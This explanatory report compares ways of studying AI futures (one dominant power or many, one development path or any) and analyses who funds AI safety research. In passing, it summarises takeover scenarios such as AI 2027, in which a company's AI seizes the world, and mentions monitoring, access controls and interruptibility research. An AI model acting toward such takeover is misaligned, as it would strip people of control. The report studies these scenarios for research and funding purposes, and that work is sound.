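# How funders choose which AI futures to study: one dominant power, many powers, or one particular path

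## What are funders choosing between?

Researchers who work on the impact of artificial intelligence study what advanced AI will do to economies, governments and people, and what anyone can do about it in advance. Companies, governments and philanthropic funders all pay for some of this work. The main philanthropic funders are the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Because the research is about AI more powerful than today's, researchers have to make assumptions about how it will arrive and who will control it. A funder who backs a study also backs its assumptions, even if the proposal doesn't state them.

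### The research

The field has no official scope. AI Impacts, a research project funded by the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, said it was studying when AI will be able to do almost anything a human can, what will happen then, and how to make it go well. Those questions still cover most of the field.

Forecasting covers when AI will advance and how fast. Strategy research covers who gains power from AI and what a government or laboratory should do given its rivals' actions. Governance research covers laws, treaties and company rules. Economists study growth, wages and ownership, but their remit keeps widening. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets out nine "Grand Challenges", which include decision-making power, safety risks and human well-being as well as growth and income distribution.

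Technical safety researchers work on the AI systems themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme at Google DeepMind. Researchers there want to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them, and to train models that do what their developers intend. They also want monitoring and access controls tight enough to limit the damage if that training fails.

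### Why a study has to assume something

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind are unusually open about their premises. They write that a plan would be infeasible "in the absence of a basic model of how AI will be developed". In their model, developers keep making AI more capable the way they do now, by adding computation and data and improving the algorithms for learning and search. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They also assume that capabilities won't leap far ahead of the inputs that produce them.

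Each of these beliefs affects which research funders support. A funder who expects advanced AI soon has reason to favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to today's training methods over theories that offer stronger guarantees but might not be ready in time. Gradual progress lets researchers test a safeguard on one generation of models and repair it before the next.

They also say that if the present approach to building AI ended, the consequences would depend a great deal on how it ended. If progress stalls, much of their research is no longer relevant, but most of the danger goes away too. If a new kind of AI replaces the current one, the danger remains, many of the plans no longer fit, and the researchers have to start rethinking.

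In *Distributional AGI Safety*, another group at the same company, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), point out that most safety methods presume one powerful system. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task people routinely do.) They instead ask what follows if general intelligence first appears in a group of less capable agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures from the documents, and a fourth runs the analysis. The first agent then writes the report, which none of them could have produced alone.

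If AGI emerged from a group of agents, testing each agent separately would miss what the group can do, and there might be no clear moment when anyone could say AGI had arrived. So Tomašev and colleagues want research on markets, reputations and audits for agents that deal with one another. Shah and colleagues' plan, however, doesn't cover harms where no single agent is at fault. Both groups work on making AGI safe, and a funder would choose between them largely by how likely it thinks AGI is to emerge from a group.

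In economics the assumptions may matter even more. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys models in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI, and others in which growth explodes or runs into bottlenecks. The results depend heavily on how completely machines can replace human labour and on how the economist thinks new ideas are produced.

### One power or many

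In a unipolar future, one group, firm, state or AI system controls the most powerful AI. The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. He meant it broadly. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody ended up enforcing on everybody else. (The moral code stretches the definition of a unipolar future, since nobody in particular would control the AI.)

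Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, has the best-known account of how AI could produce a singleton, a world with one dominant power. The first superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. It could then form a singleton.

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) hosted an online discussion of how large an advantage one project would need to outcompete the rest of the world. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive. A commenter thought this was too high, since a project could target the world's armies and leave most of the economy alone, or could steal what it didn't make. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with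 a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He accepted that a very fast jump in capability could produce a dominant power, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

In a multipolar future, several actors control advanced AI and none of them dominates. Grace (2015), in *Event*, described a society that continues to contain a large number of similarly influential agents. Open Philanthropy's public page for a grant to the economist Robin Hanson, *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), gives a nearly identical definition.

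The simplest picture of such a future is an economy with many competing owners of AI. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider where such an economy might lead. They start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow through the generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. Until now, capital and labour have complemented each other. In their example, hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, and hands gain value when hammers are plentiful, so workers have benefited as capital accumulated. Full automation would remove this limit on inequality, because capital could be used without workers.

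Nobody has to seize the world for this to happen. But in the end point they have in mind, the descendants of the most patient AI investors control all the galaxies. That outcome is multipolar mainly because there would be more than one descendant. In his reply, *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the key assumptions in economic debates about AI are "often unstated and even unrealized".

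The number of AI systems is separate from the number of actors in control. If one firm ran a million agents and had no serious rival, the future would be unipolar. Bostrom's singleton could likewise contain an enormous variety of independent agents, each with its own goals.

Beren's impression in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) is that most writing about AI, at least until recently, has assumed a single winner. He thinks some people argue for this assumption on the ground that an AI could improve itself explosively fast, while others make it without argument. He is one blogger and gives no counts, but his impression agrees with what Tomašev and colleagues report about technical safety methods.

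### One path or any path

A path-specific analysis assumes one route to advanced AI, or one sequence of events, and covers what would follow from it. A path-general analysis is meant to hold whichever route AI development takes.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is probably the purest path-specific study. Hanson assumes that the first truly smart machines are brain emulations, or "ems". To make an em, someone scans a human brain, then runs a model with the same connections on a fast computer. He also assumes that ems are cheap to make, that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that ordinary AI is less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. He then applies textbook economics, physics and social science to this scenario, one topic at a time.

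Hanson's argument about wages shows his method. Owners can copy an em as often as they like, so a worker who is good at a job can fill every vacancy for it. Once about 1,000 people have had their brains scanned and their ems compete for work, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of what it costs to rent the hardware and utilities an em runs on. Growth would speed up, because factories could turn out workers as fast as machines, and the economy might double every few weeks. He applies the same method to cities, law, war and marriage.

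Ordinary AI has pulled far ahead of brain emulation since 2016, so the book's premise looks much less plausible than it did then. Hanson himself puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Fitch reminded him of this in an interview in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, and read the book more as a model of how to do serious futurism. Some of the reasoning may also hold even if the premise fails. Any worker that an employer can copy for the price of hardware ought to put similar pressure on wages, whether or not it began as a brain scan.

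*Capital in the 22nd Century* is much nearer the general end. Its argument about saving and returns assumes full automation but doesn't depend on which kind of machine does the automating. *Superintelligence* also covers several routes, including AI software, brain emulation and the biological improvement of human minds. Neither is perfectly general, and it's hard to see how any study could be.

### Two questions, four combinations

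How many actors hold control is a separate question from how AI gets built, so a study can address both. *The Age of Em* is both multipolar and path-specific because it follows a single technical route to a world of many rival clans of ems, where a clan is all the copies of one original person. The usual example of a unipolar, path-specific study is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which, by Beren's summary, one company's AI takes over the world alone or in coalition with its Chinese rival.

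| | Follows one path | Aims to hold on any path |
|---|---|---|
| **One dominant power** | *AI 2027* | *Superintelligence* |
| **Many powers** | Hanson, *The Age of Em* | Trammell and Patel, *Capital in the 22nd Century* |

Other people have drawn similar grids. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios, each with two endings, based on two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones lead the development. Speed is only part of what a path involves, but each scenario also lists its assumptions. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and progress has flattened by late 2026. That didn't happen, which is a risk of describing any particular path.

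AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, drawn from a workshop in January 2015, also separates these questions. One part covers paths to multipolar scenarios, another covers what would happen in them, and a further part covers safety. A researcher could study what would happen in a multipolar scenario without having settled how it would come about.

But the answers affect each other. If AI improves in a few big leaps, the developer that makes one may end up alone in the lead, whereas control is more likely to stay spread out if progress comes through thousands of small steps by different developers. This is presumably why Grace's proposed projects for the same workshop included collecting records of how "lumpy" past successes in AI had been. It also means that *Superintelligence* doesn't quite fit its cell of the table. The book covers many routes to a superintelligent machine,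 but on Christiano's view only a fast one could lead to a single ruler.

### The vocabulary of grants

A funder with a million dollars for this kind of research could choose breadth, by making ten grants of $100,000 to study different futures or questions, or depth, by giving the whole sum to one team for several years. Ten small studies make it more likely that someone studies the future that happens, but no team would study it for long.

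A funder can wait for researchers to propose ideas, or it can publish a request for proposals (RFP), a public call for applications that describes the work the funder wants. An RFP influences what the field studies before anyone applies. If a funder requests studies of concentrated power, it will mostly get those.

Room for more funding is the useful work that won't happen unless this funder pays for it. Even an excellent project has none if a rich backer has already agreed to fund it. Open Philanthropy judged that Hanson would have turned to other research without its money, and was fairly confident that no other funder planned to support the work.

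Marginal value is the good that the next dollar does, which can differ greatly from the average good per dollar so far. Imagine an institute that has spent $2 million on 20 useful reports, an average of $100,000 each. Another $100,000 might pay for a twenty-first report, but if the institute has run out of good researchers to hire, it might pay for almost nothing, and a funder couldn't tell this from the average. In that case, a new group with no record could be the better place for the money.

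Funders rarely use unipolar, multipolar or path-specific as official categories, so this report uses the labels to compare choices that funders may have made for other reasons. Open Philanthropy did describe Hanson's project as "multipolar", but it filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", together with grants for computing equipment and for training new researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announced grants by subject, including the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and a new centre for policy research. Some of that work doesn't fit any cell of the table. For example, one grant went to a project on getting AI systems to explain their decisions to people, which would be useful whether there were one dominant power or many.

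## Who pays for research on AI risk, and how concentrated is the money?

Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025. Longview Philanthropy came second, with less than a sixth as much. These figures cover everything funders count as AI safety: technical research, policy work, training for new researchers, and some studies of AI futures. Nobody publishes a total for futures research alone, so any estimate of it has to start from the larger sum.

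### The main funders

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports, along with global health and farm animal welfare, and its staff usually look for projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that it directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organization was on track to give $2 billion in 2026.

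Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but it also runs its own funds. It had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026, so it directed two-thirds of the total in those six months.

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it. Its holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* (story quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, nearly all of it to local groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 of them. The foundation has since started a programme on "AI resilience". Its four areas are engineered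 pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people (Zaremba, *Resilience in the age of AI*).

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly known as Polaris Ventures, pays for work on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Its interest in cooperation probably makes its stated focus the closest of any funder's to research on multipolar futures. Its grants run from $100,000 to $15 million, and it also invests for profit.

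Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It typically gives $30–40 million a year across about 100 grants, most of them for reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Tallinn's priorities include restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gives mainly to academics. Safety is a small part of its AI portfolio, which leans towards useful applications and faster progress.

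Two funders specialise in small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000. It has published no update on its grants since early 2024 and has been looking for new leaders. Manifund, a website that Austin Chen started in 2023, publishes all its grants and lets chosen individuals give out money on their own judgement.

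The Future of Life Institute is harder to compare with other funders. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then worth $665 million, more than all the funders in the table below together gave to AI safety in 2025. But the size of the gift is a poor guide to the institute's yearly spending on research, because the institute does more than make grants. Future of Life Institute's *Our work* includes films, a podcast, a national advertising campaign and an index that grades AI companies on safety, as well as grants and fellowships.

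### One funder's share

The figures in this table come from a summer 2026 public digest of AI safety funders. They are rough, and many are the compiler's best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | 226 | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not known | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 89 | $30M |
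| Macroscopic | $30M | not known | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | not known | not known |
| Manifund | $6M | 234 | $6M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | not known | not known |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0 | $4M |
| **Total** | **$554M** | | **$1,780M** |

Coefficient Giving accounts for $400 million of the $554 million total for 2025, or 72%. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure for the year, $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (the recruitment and training of people for the field). Using that figure, and reducing the total to match, lowers the share to just under 70%.

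The largest funder's share is forecast to fall to 56% in 2026, even though the amount it gives more than doubles. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding up the squares. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. That number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for the 2026 forecasts. So the field is becoming less dependent on one funder, but its funding is still about as concentrated as if it came from two or three equal-sized funders.

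Some dollars appear in the table twice. Coefficient Giving has given money to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its income from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Lightcone Commons is new in 2026, but its money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. Double counting makes Coefficient Giving's share look slightly too small. Removing the three funders most likely to be passing on other people's money in 2025 (Manifund, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund) raises its share from 72% to 75%.

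Missing funders are a bigger problem, and including them would lower Coefficient Giving's share. The table omits the Future of Life Institute, governments, ordinary university budgets and the safety teams inside AI companies. Together, they would have had to give $246 million in 2025 to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half. The Future of Life Institute seems unlikely to have done that alone, because it would have had to grant more than a third of the Buterin gift in a single year. Governments or companies could have spent that much, depending on what counts as AI safety.

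The 2026 figures are less certain. Longview's is based on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for its whole resilience programme, which also covers pandemics and young people. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is more certain, since the funder committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

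The field is much less concentrated by number of grants than by money. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient Giving made 226, although Manifund had about 1.5% as much money. The average grant was about $26,000 at Manifund and nearly $1.8 million at Coefficient Giving. A researcher who wants three months' pay to write a paper can ask several funders, while a team that wants $10 million to work on one scenario for five years can ask perhaps four or five, and might not suit all of them.

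### From a few million dollars to a billion

In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, which went into the first grant programme for AI safety. Open Philanthropy spent about $1.2 million on technical safety that year, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 money was one grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated the whole field's 2017 spending at about $9 million, so it can't have included that grant. Because the field was so small, estimates of its total spending depended heavily on whether OpenAI's work was considered safety research.

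By 2019 the usual estimate of spending on AI risk research was $40 million a year, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants alone came to $82 million. Some of those grants covered several years of work, including $11 million over five years for a centre at Berkeley. A funder's yearly total may therefore peak just because it signed its largest agreements that year.

In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund, and for a few months the field had a second very large donor. The fund gave an estimated $19 million to $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The lower figure counts only named grants. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, received $6.6 million in July.

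FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The new grants stopped, and many groups that had received money after 11 August had to return it. It is probably unfair to measure the field's loss by comparing the $19 million with the roughly $160 million that the fund had promised, as some people do, because the fund also supported work on pandemics and other causes. The loss was still serious, because groups that had hired people on the strength of an FTX grant had to find replacement funding, and Open Philanthropy was by far the largest funder left.

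The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million in 2023, up from $18 million in 2022. Governments also began funding this work that year. In April the UK announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. The United States, Canada, Australia and the European Union then set up their own institutes or offices.

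### Have governments overtaken philanthropy?

A dataset on the history of AI safety, published in 2026, led its compiler to conclude that government money overtook philanthropic money around 2023. The dataset records 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as a new organisation, a paper or a grant. Each entry has a year, an actor, a type, a research direction, a source and, where money changed hands, an amount. The compiler counts 79 itemised grants worth a total of $764 million, keeps venture capital separate, and compares the money with the number of papers published.

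Over the whole period, philanthropists account for $415 million of the itemised money in the dataset, governments for $339 million, and a fund set up by AI companies for $9 million.

The claim that governments put more money into AI safety than philanthropic funders did is reasonable for 2023 alone, if the UK's £100 million (about $125 million) is counted in the year it was announced. That year Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million to all its causes, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave perhaps $4 million. The UK's commitment was about a third larger than these combined, but the taskforce is very unlikely to have spent it all by December.

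After that, philanthropic funding again exceeded government funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its 2025 commitments alone were larger than all the government funding in the dataset, across all countries and years combined.

The dataset doesn't show this because it includes so few of Coefficient Giving's grants. Its 79 itemised grants from Open Philanthropy total $177 million across all years, less than half of the digest's figure for 2025 alone. Coefficient Giving made 226 public grants in that year. The dataset also gives a figure of $304 million for the organisation, based on yearly totals up to 2024, but that is still too low to compare with the present. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $144 million comes from complete yearly totals, so the undercount mostly affects the largest philanthropic funder.

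The government entries may be too high, which would make governments look bigger relative to philanthropists than they are. Canada's C$50 million covers five years and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four, but both appear in full. Some entries are announced budgets, and governments may spend less.

Public and private money also mix. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe AI. OpenAI has funded independent alignment research through the UK's AI Security Institute, partly because the institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Those grants could be counted as either government or corporate funding.

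Government institutes have things that philanthropists lack, such as official standing with AI companies. But Berger told Smith that the institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. Berger isn't a neutral judge of this, because his organisation funds groups that hire from the same small pool of people.

### Donors from the AI companies

The money could grow much faster from 2027. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the charitable money that could follow:

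- The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, which would bring roughly $53 billion more in matching shares from the company.
- The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

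Little of this money can reach researchers yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for giving. Employees who donate may use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and choose the charities later, with no deadline.

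No one knows how much will go to AI safety. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reported that Anthropic plans to keep much of its own safety research inside the company and named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would be $1.85 billion, slightly more than the table's total for 2026.

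The OpenAI Foundation is already moving faster. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in December that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months, across all its programmes, and had paid out several hundred million. That would still be well under 1% of its assets.

Coefficient Giving is spending more now partly because it expects these donors to arrive. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it reasons that a dollar today is worth more to them than a dollar in two years. If it's right, the groups it enlarges in 2026 will be best placed to receive the new money, and its choices will keep shaping the field after its share of funding has shrunk.

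The number of donors may also be a poor guide to how independent they are. Thousands of Anthropic employees could give separately, but the value of their gifts would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost all in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though according to AsiaOne a spokesperson said he and Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. A crash in AI shares could therefore hit several large funders at once, as the FTX bankruptcy hit one. Funding for research on unipolar futures is also awkward, because some of the donors would work at, or own much of, a company that could become the dominant power.

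### How much goes to studying futures?

The available figures allow only a loose guess. In the history dataset, fieldbuilding accounts for $326 million, or 43% of the itemised money, and tests of what AI models can do account for another $97 million. The dataset's research directions also include forecasting and "macrostrategy", the broad study of humanity's long-run prospects, but the compiler groups them with mathematical work on ideal agents and on how machines might learn human values.

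That group's share of recorded events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but the number of events barely changed, from six out of nine to about five out of 82 non-financial events. Because the later period is also much shorter, the study of futures probably continued at about the same rate or a little faster while everything else grew.

Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks where AI is heading, with $68 million over three years. That is about $23 million a year, or roughly 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Some of it will pay for benchmarks and data, though Epoch is also adding work on the economics of AI. By comparison, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Smaller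 grants for scenarios, forecasts and strategy would add to the 2%. A total of a few percent seems plausible, but sorting the grants properly could easily change that estimate.

If research on future employment counts as the study of AI futures, AI companies and their foundations may already be its largest funders. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market, nearly three times the Epoch grant, and the OpenAI Foundation has a separate programme on jobs and the economy.

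Funders also do some of this research themselves. In 2025 Claire Zabel started a team at Coefficient Giving to work out what the funder should do if AI transforms the world within a few years. Its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Zabel's team is studying one particular path, but because its members are staff, their work doesn't show up in any list of grants.

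## Why did the first grant round favour breadth, and what did it get?

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million after it held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The AI safety field had never had that much money. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that AI safety work cost $1.75 million in 2014, and that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all of it.

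The institute ran an open competition instead of giving most of the money to those two. It chose 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants, and more than half of the winners got less than $150,000.

### The competition

The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) opened funding to any project that would make AI more robust or more beneficial. The institute offered project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams working for up to three years, and centre grants of up to $1.5 million for a new centre on AI policy and forecasting. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education, but it would adjust those shares to suit the applications it received.

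The first round moved quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gave applicants less than six weeks to submit a short summary and a rough budget. A panel screened these and invited some teams to write a full proposal of up to 15 single-spaced pages. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals, and a second panel ranked them in late June by expected impact per dollar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), applicants requested $105 million, or about $350,000 each. About one in eight won a grant, and the grants totalled roughly 6% of the amount requested.

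The institute announced a total of about $7 million, although the grants in its own list add up to $6.7 million, and the Future of Life Institute later gave the figure as $6.5 million. The list breaks down like this:

| Type of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4.76M | $149,000 |
| Strategy centre | 1 | $1.50M | $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45M | $112,000 |
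| **All** | **37** | **$6.70M** | **$181,000** |

The projects had little in common beyond their broad aim. One team wanted to prove mathematically that AI software was correct, another studied how trading algorithms might set off a financial crisis, and a third drafted a code of ethics for AI researchers. A few assumed a particular kind of future. David Parkes at Harvard got $200,000 to design rules for a multipolar world, with huge numbers of AIs and many different owners. Seth Herd at the University of Colorado got $98,400 to study one specific path, in which AI has motivations modelled on the human brain's.

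The Future of Life Institute planned to narrow its focus later. When it announced the winners, it said it would put the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift into whichever areas emerged as most promising. Under its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), a committee would review every multi-year grant annually and could end, cut or increase it. The plan was to try many things cheaply and then back the ones that worked, which assumes somebody can tell which those are within a year or two.

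### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy followed the competition closely from the beginning and added $1,186,000 to Musk's $6 million. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that staff thought it too early to be confident about which research would matter once AI became advanced enough to be dangerous. They hoped to support experts from many backgrounds, and were pleased that the proposals differed so much from one another and from earlier work. They preferred some topics, including transparency, robustness in unfamiliar situations and general forecasting, but with low confidence.

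This is a reasonable argument for breadth, but it only works if a funder can learn enough from a small grant. If a direction needs five people for five years before anyone can tell whether it's any good, a funder could try 30 directions and learn very little about any of them.

Open Philanthropy also had a reason to fund more people almost regardless of what they proposed. The round was the first competition to offer mainstream academics money for AI safety research, and the staff worried that rejection might cause talented applicants to lose interest in the subject.

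The staff also saw room for more funding. Musk's contribution was capped at $6 million, and they thought the competition was very unlikely to fund the extra proposals without their support. They thought some of those projects might well find money elsewhere, but accepted this because they wanted the whole competition to succeed. They chose $1,186,000 because it would cover all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

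In return, Open Philanthropy got a say in which proposals were funded. Dario Amodei, then one of its scientific advisers and later a founder of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-stage proposals that seemed likely to be rejected. Ten of them advanced to the next stage, and four won grants.

The Future of Life Institute worked with Open Philanthropy to judge proposals while also asking it for money, so it had an incentive to make the applications sound good. It gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many first-stage proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found the general standard strong but significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

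### How the rules made grants smaller

Uncertainty about research directions explains only some of the breadth. The rules also favoured thin budgets.

Musk gave the money on condition that the institute pay it out evenly, $2 million a year for three years. All the projects were due to start in the same year and most applicants wanted equal yearly amounts, so the first year's $2 million limited how many could begin. If half of it had gone to one-year projects, $1 million would have gone unspent in each of the next two years.

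Open Philanthropy's contribution helped because it could pay for shorter projects. Its staff also asked some applicants to spread a one- or two-year budget over a longer period, and many agreed. A $150,000 project that takes three years instead of one uses $50,000 of the first year's money, which leaves enough for two more like it. However, each project then has less to spend per year.

The institute also capped overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for things like buildings and administration, at 15%. It told finalists in an email, which Open Philanthropy quotes, that $250,000 on these terms would pay for as much research as a significantly larger federal grant. In the same email, it predicted that a $250,000 project would have much better odds than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project better odds still. It urged applicants to "do whatever you can to lower your project's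 budget".

Either the applicants followed this advice or the reviewers, who could suggest budget changes, applied it. The advertised range for projects started at $100,000, but ten of the 32 got less than that, and only three got more than $250,000.

Some recipients could do a lot with a small grant. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that $49,310 from the institute and $8,700 from Oxford would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. A small grant might have appealed less to a professor in a leading computer science department. She would have had to write a long proposal, and perhaps argue with her university about overheads, for what might have been $60,000 a year. Open Philanthropy later noted that this was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. The money also came as a series of one-year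 grants, which made it harder to plan hires.

Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the two stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budgets were part of the reason, but never got to ask those teams. The applicants it spoke to who were considering withdrawing stayed in, so there is little evidence for this suspicion.

It also suspected that the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning, then a fairly new topic, was scarce among the winners. The round was an open call, so it could cover only what people proposed and were willing to see through. Only two of the 32 project summaries are mainly about deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, and those two grants come to about $142,000, or 2% of the total. Other projects had methods that might also apply to deep learning. Still, for a round that was supposed to hedge between directions, this was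 a large gap in the direction AI took.

### The one large grant

The $1.5 million grant for a centre went to Nick Bostrom at Oxford, less than a year after he published *Superintelligence*. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) describes the centre as a joint one between the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), Bostrom led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh.

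The institute spread its technical safety funding across many projects, but most of its money for research on AI futures went to the centre. By a rough sorting, six of the 37 grants paid mainly for studying how AI would develop and what it would do to the world. Besides the centre's grant, these funded AI Impacts, Seth Baum's study of pathways to superintelligence, Owen Cotton-Barratt's model for dividing effort between scenarios, Michael Webb's work on tax policy during full automation, and Bart Selman's on how fast AI might move beyond human level. Those five projects got about $370,000 between them, and the centre got the remaining four-fifths of the money for the six grants.

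That bet wasn't tied to a unipolar future, despite Bostrom's book. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists the centre's early output, including a paper by Bostrom on openness in AI development that covered "singleton versus multipolar scenarios" and races between developers. Toby Ord drafted a comparison with the atomic bomb and presented early work on arms races, suggesting that rational rivals would have strong incentives to avoid a reckless race. The centre also did technical research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. With several years of funding, it could study both kinds of future, which a team with $60,000 a year probably couldn't.

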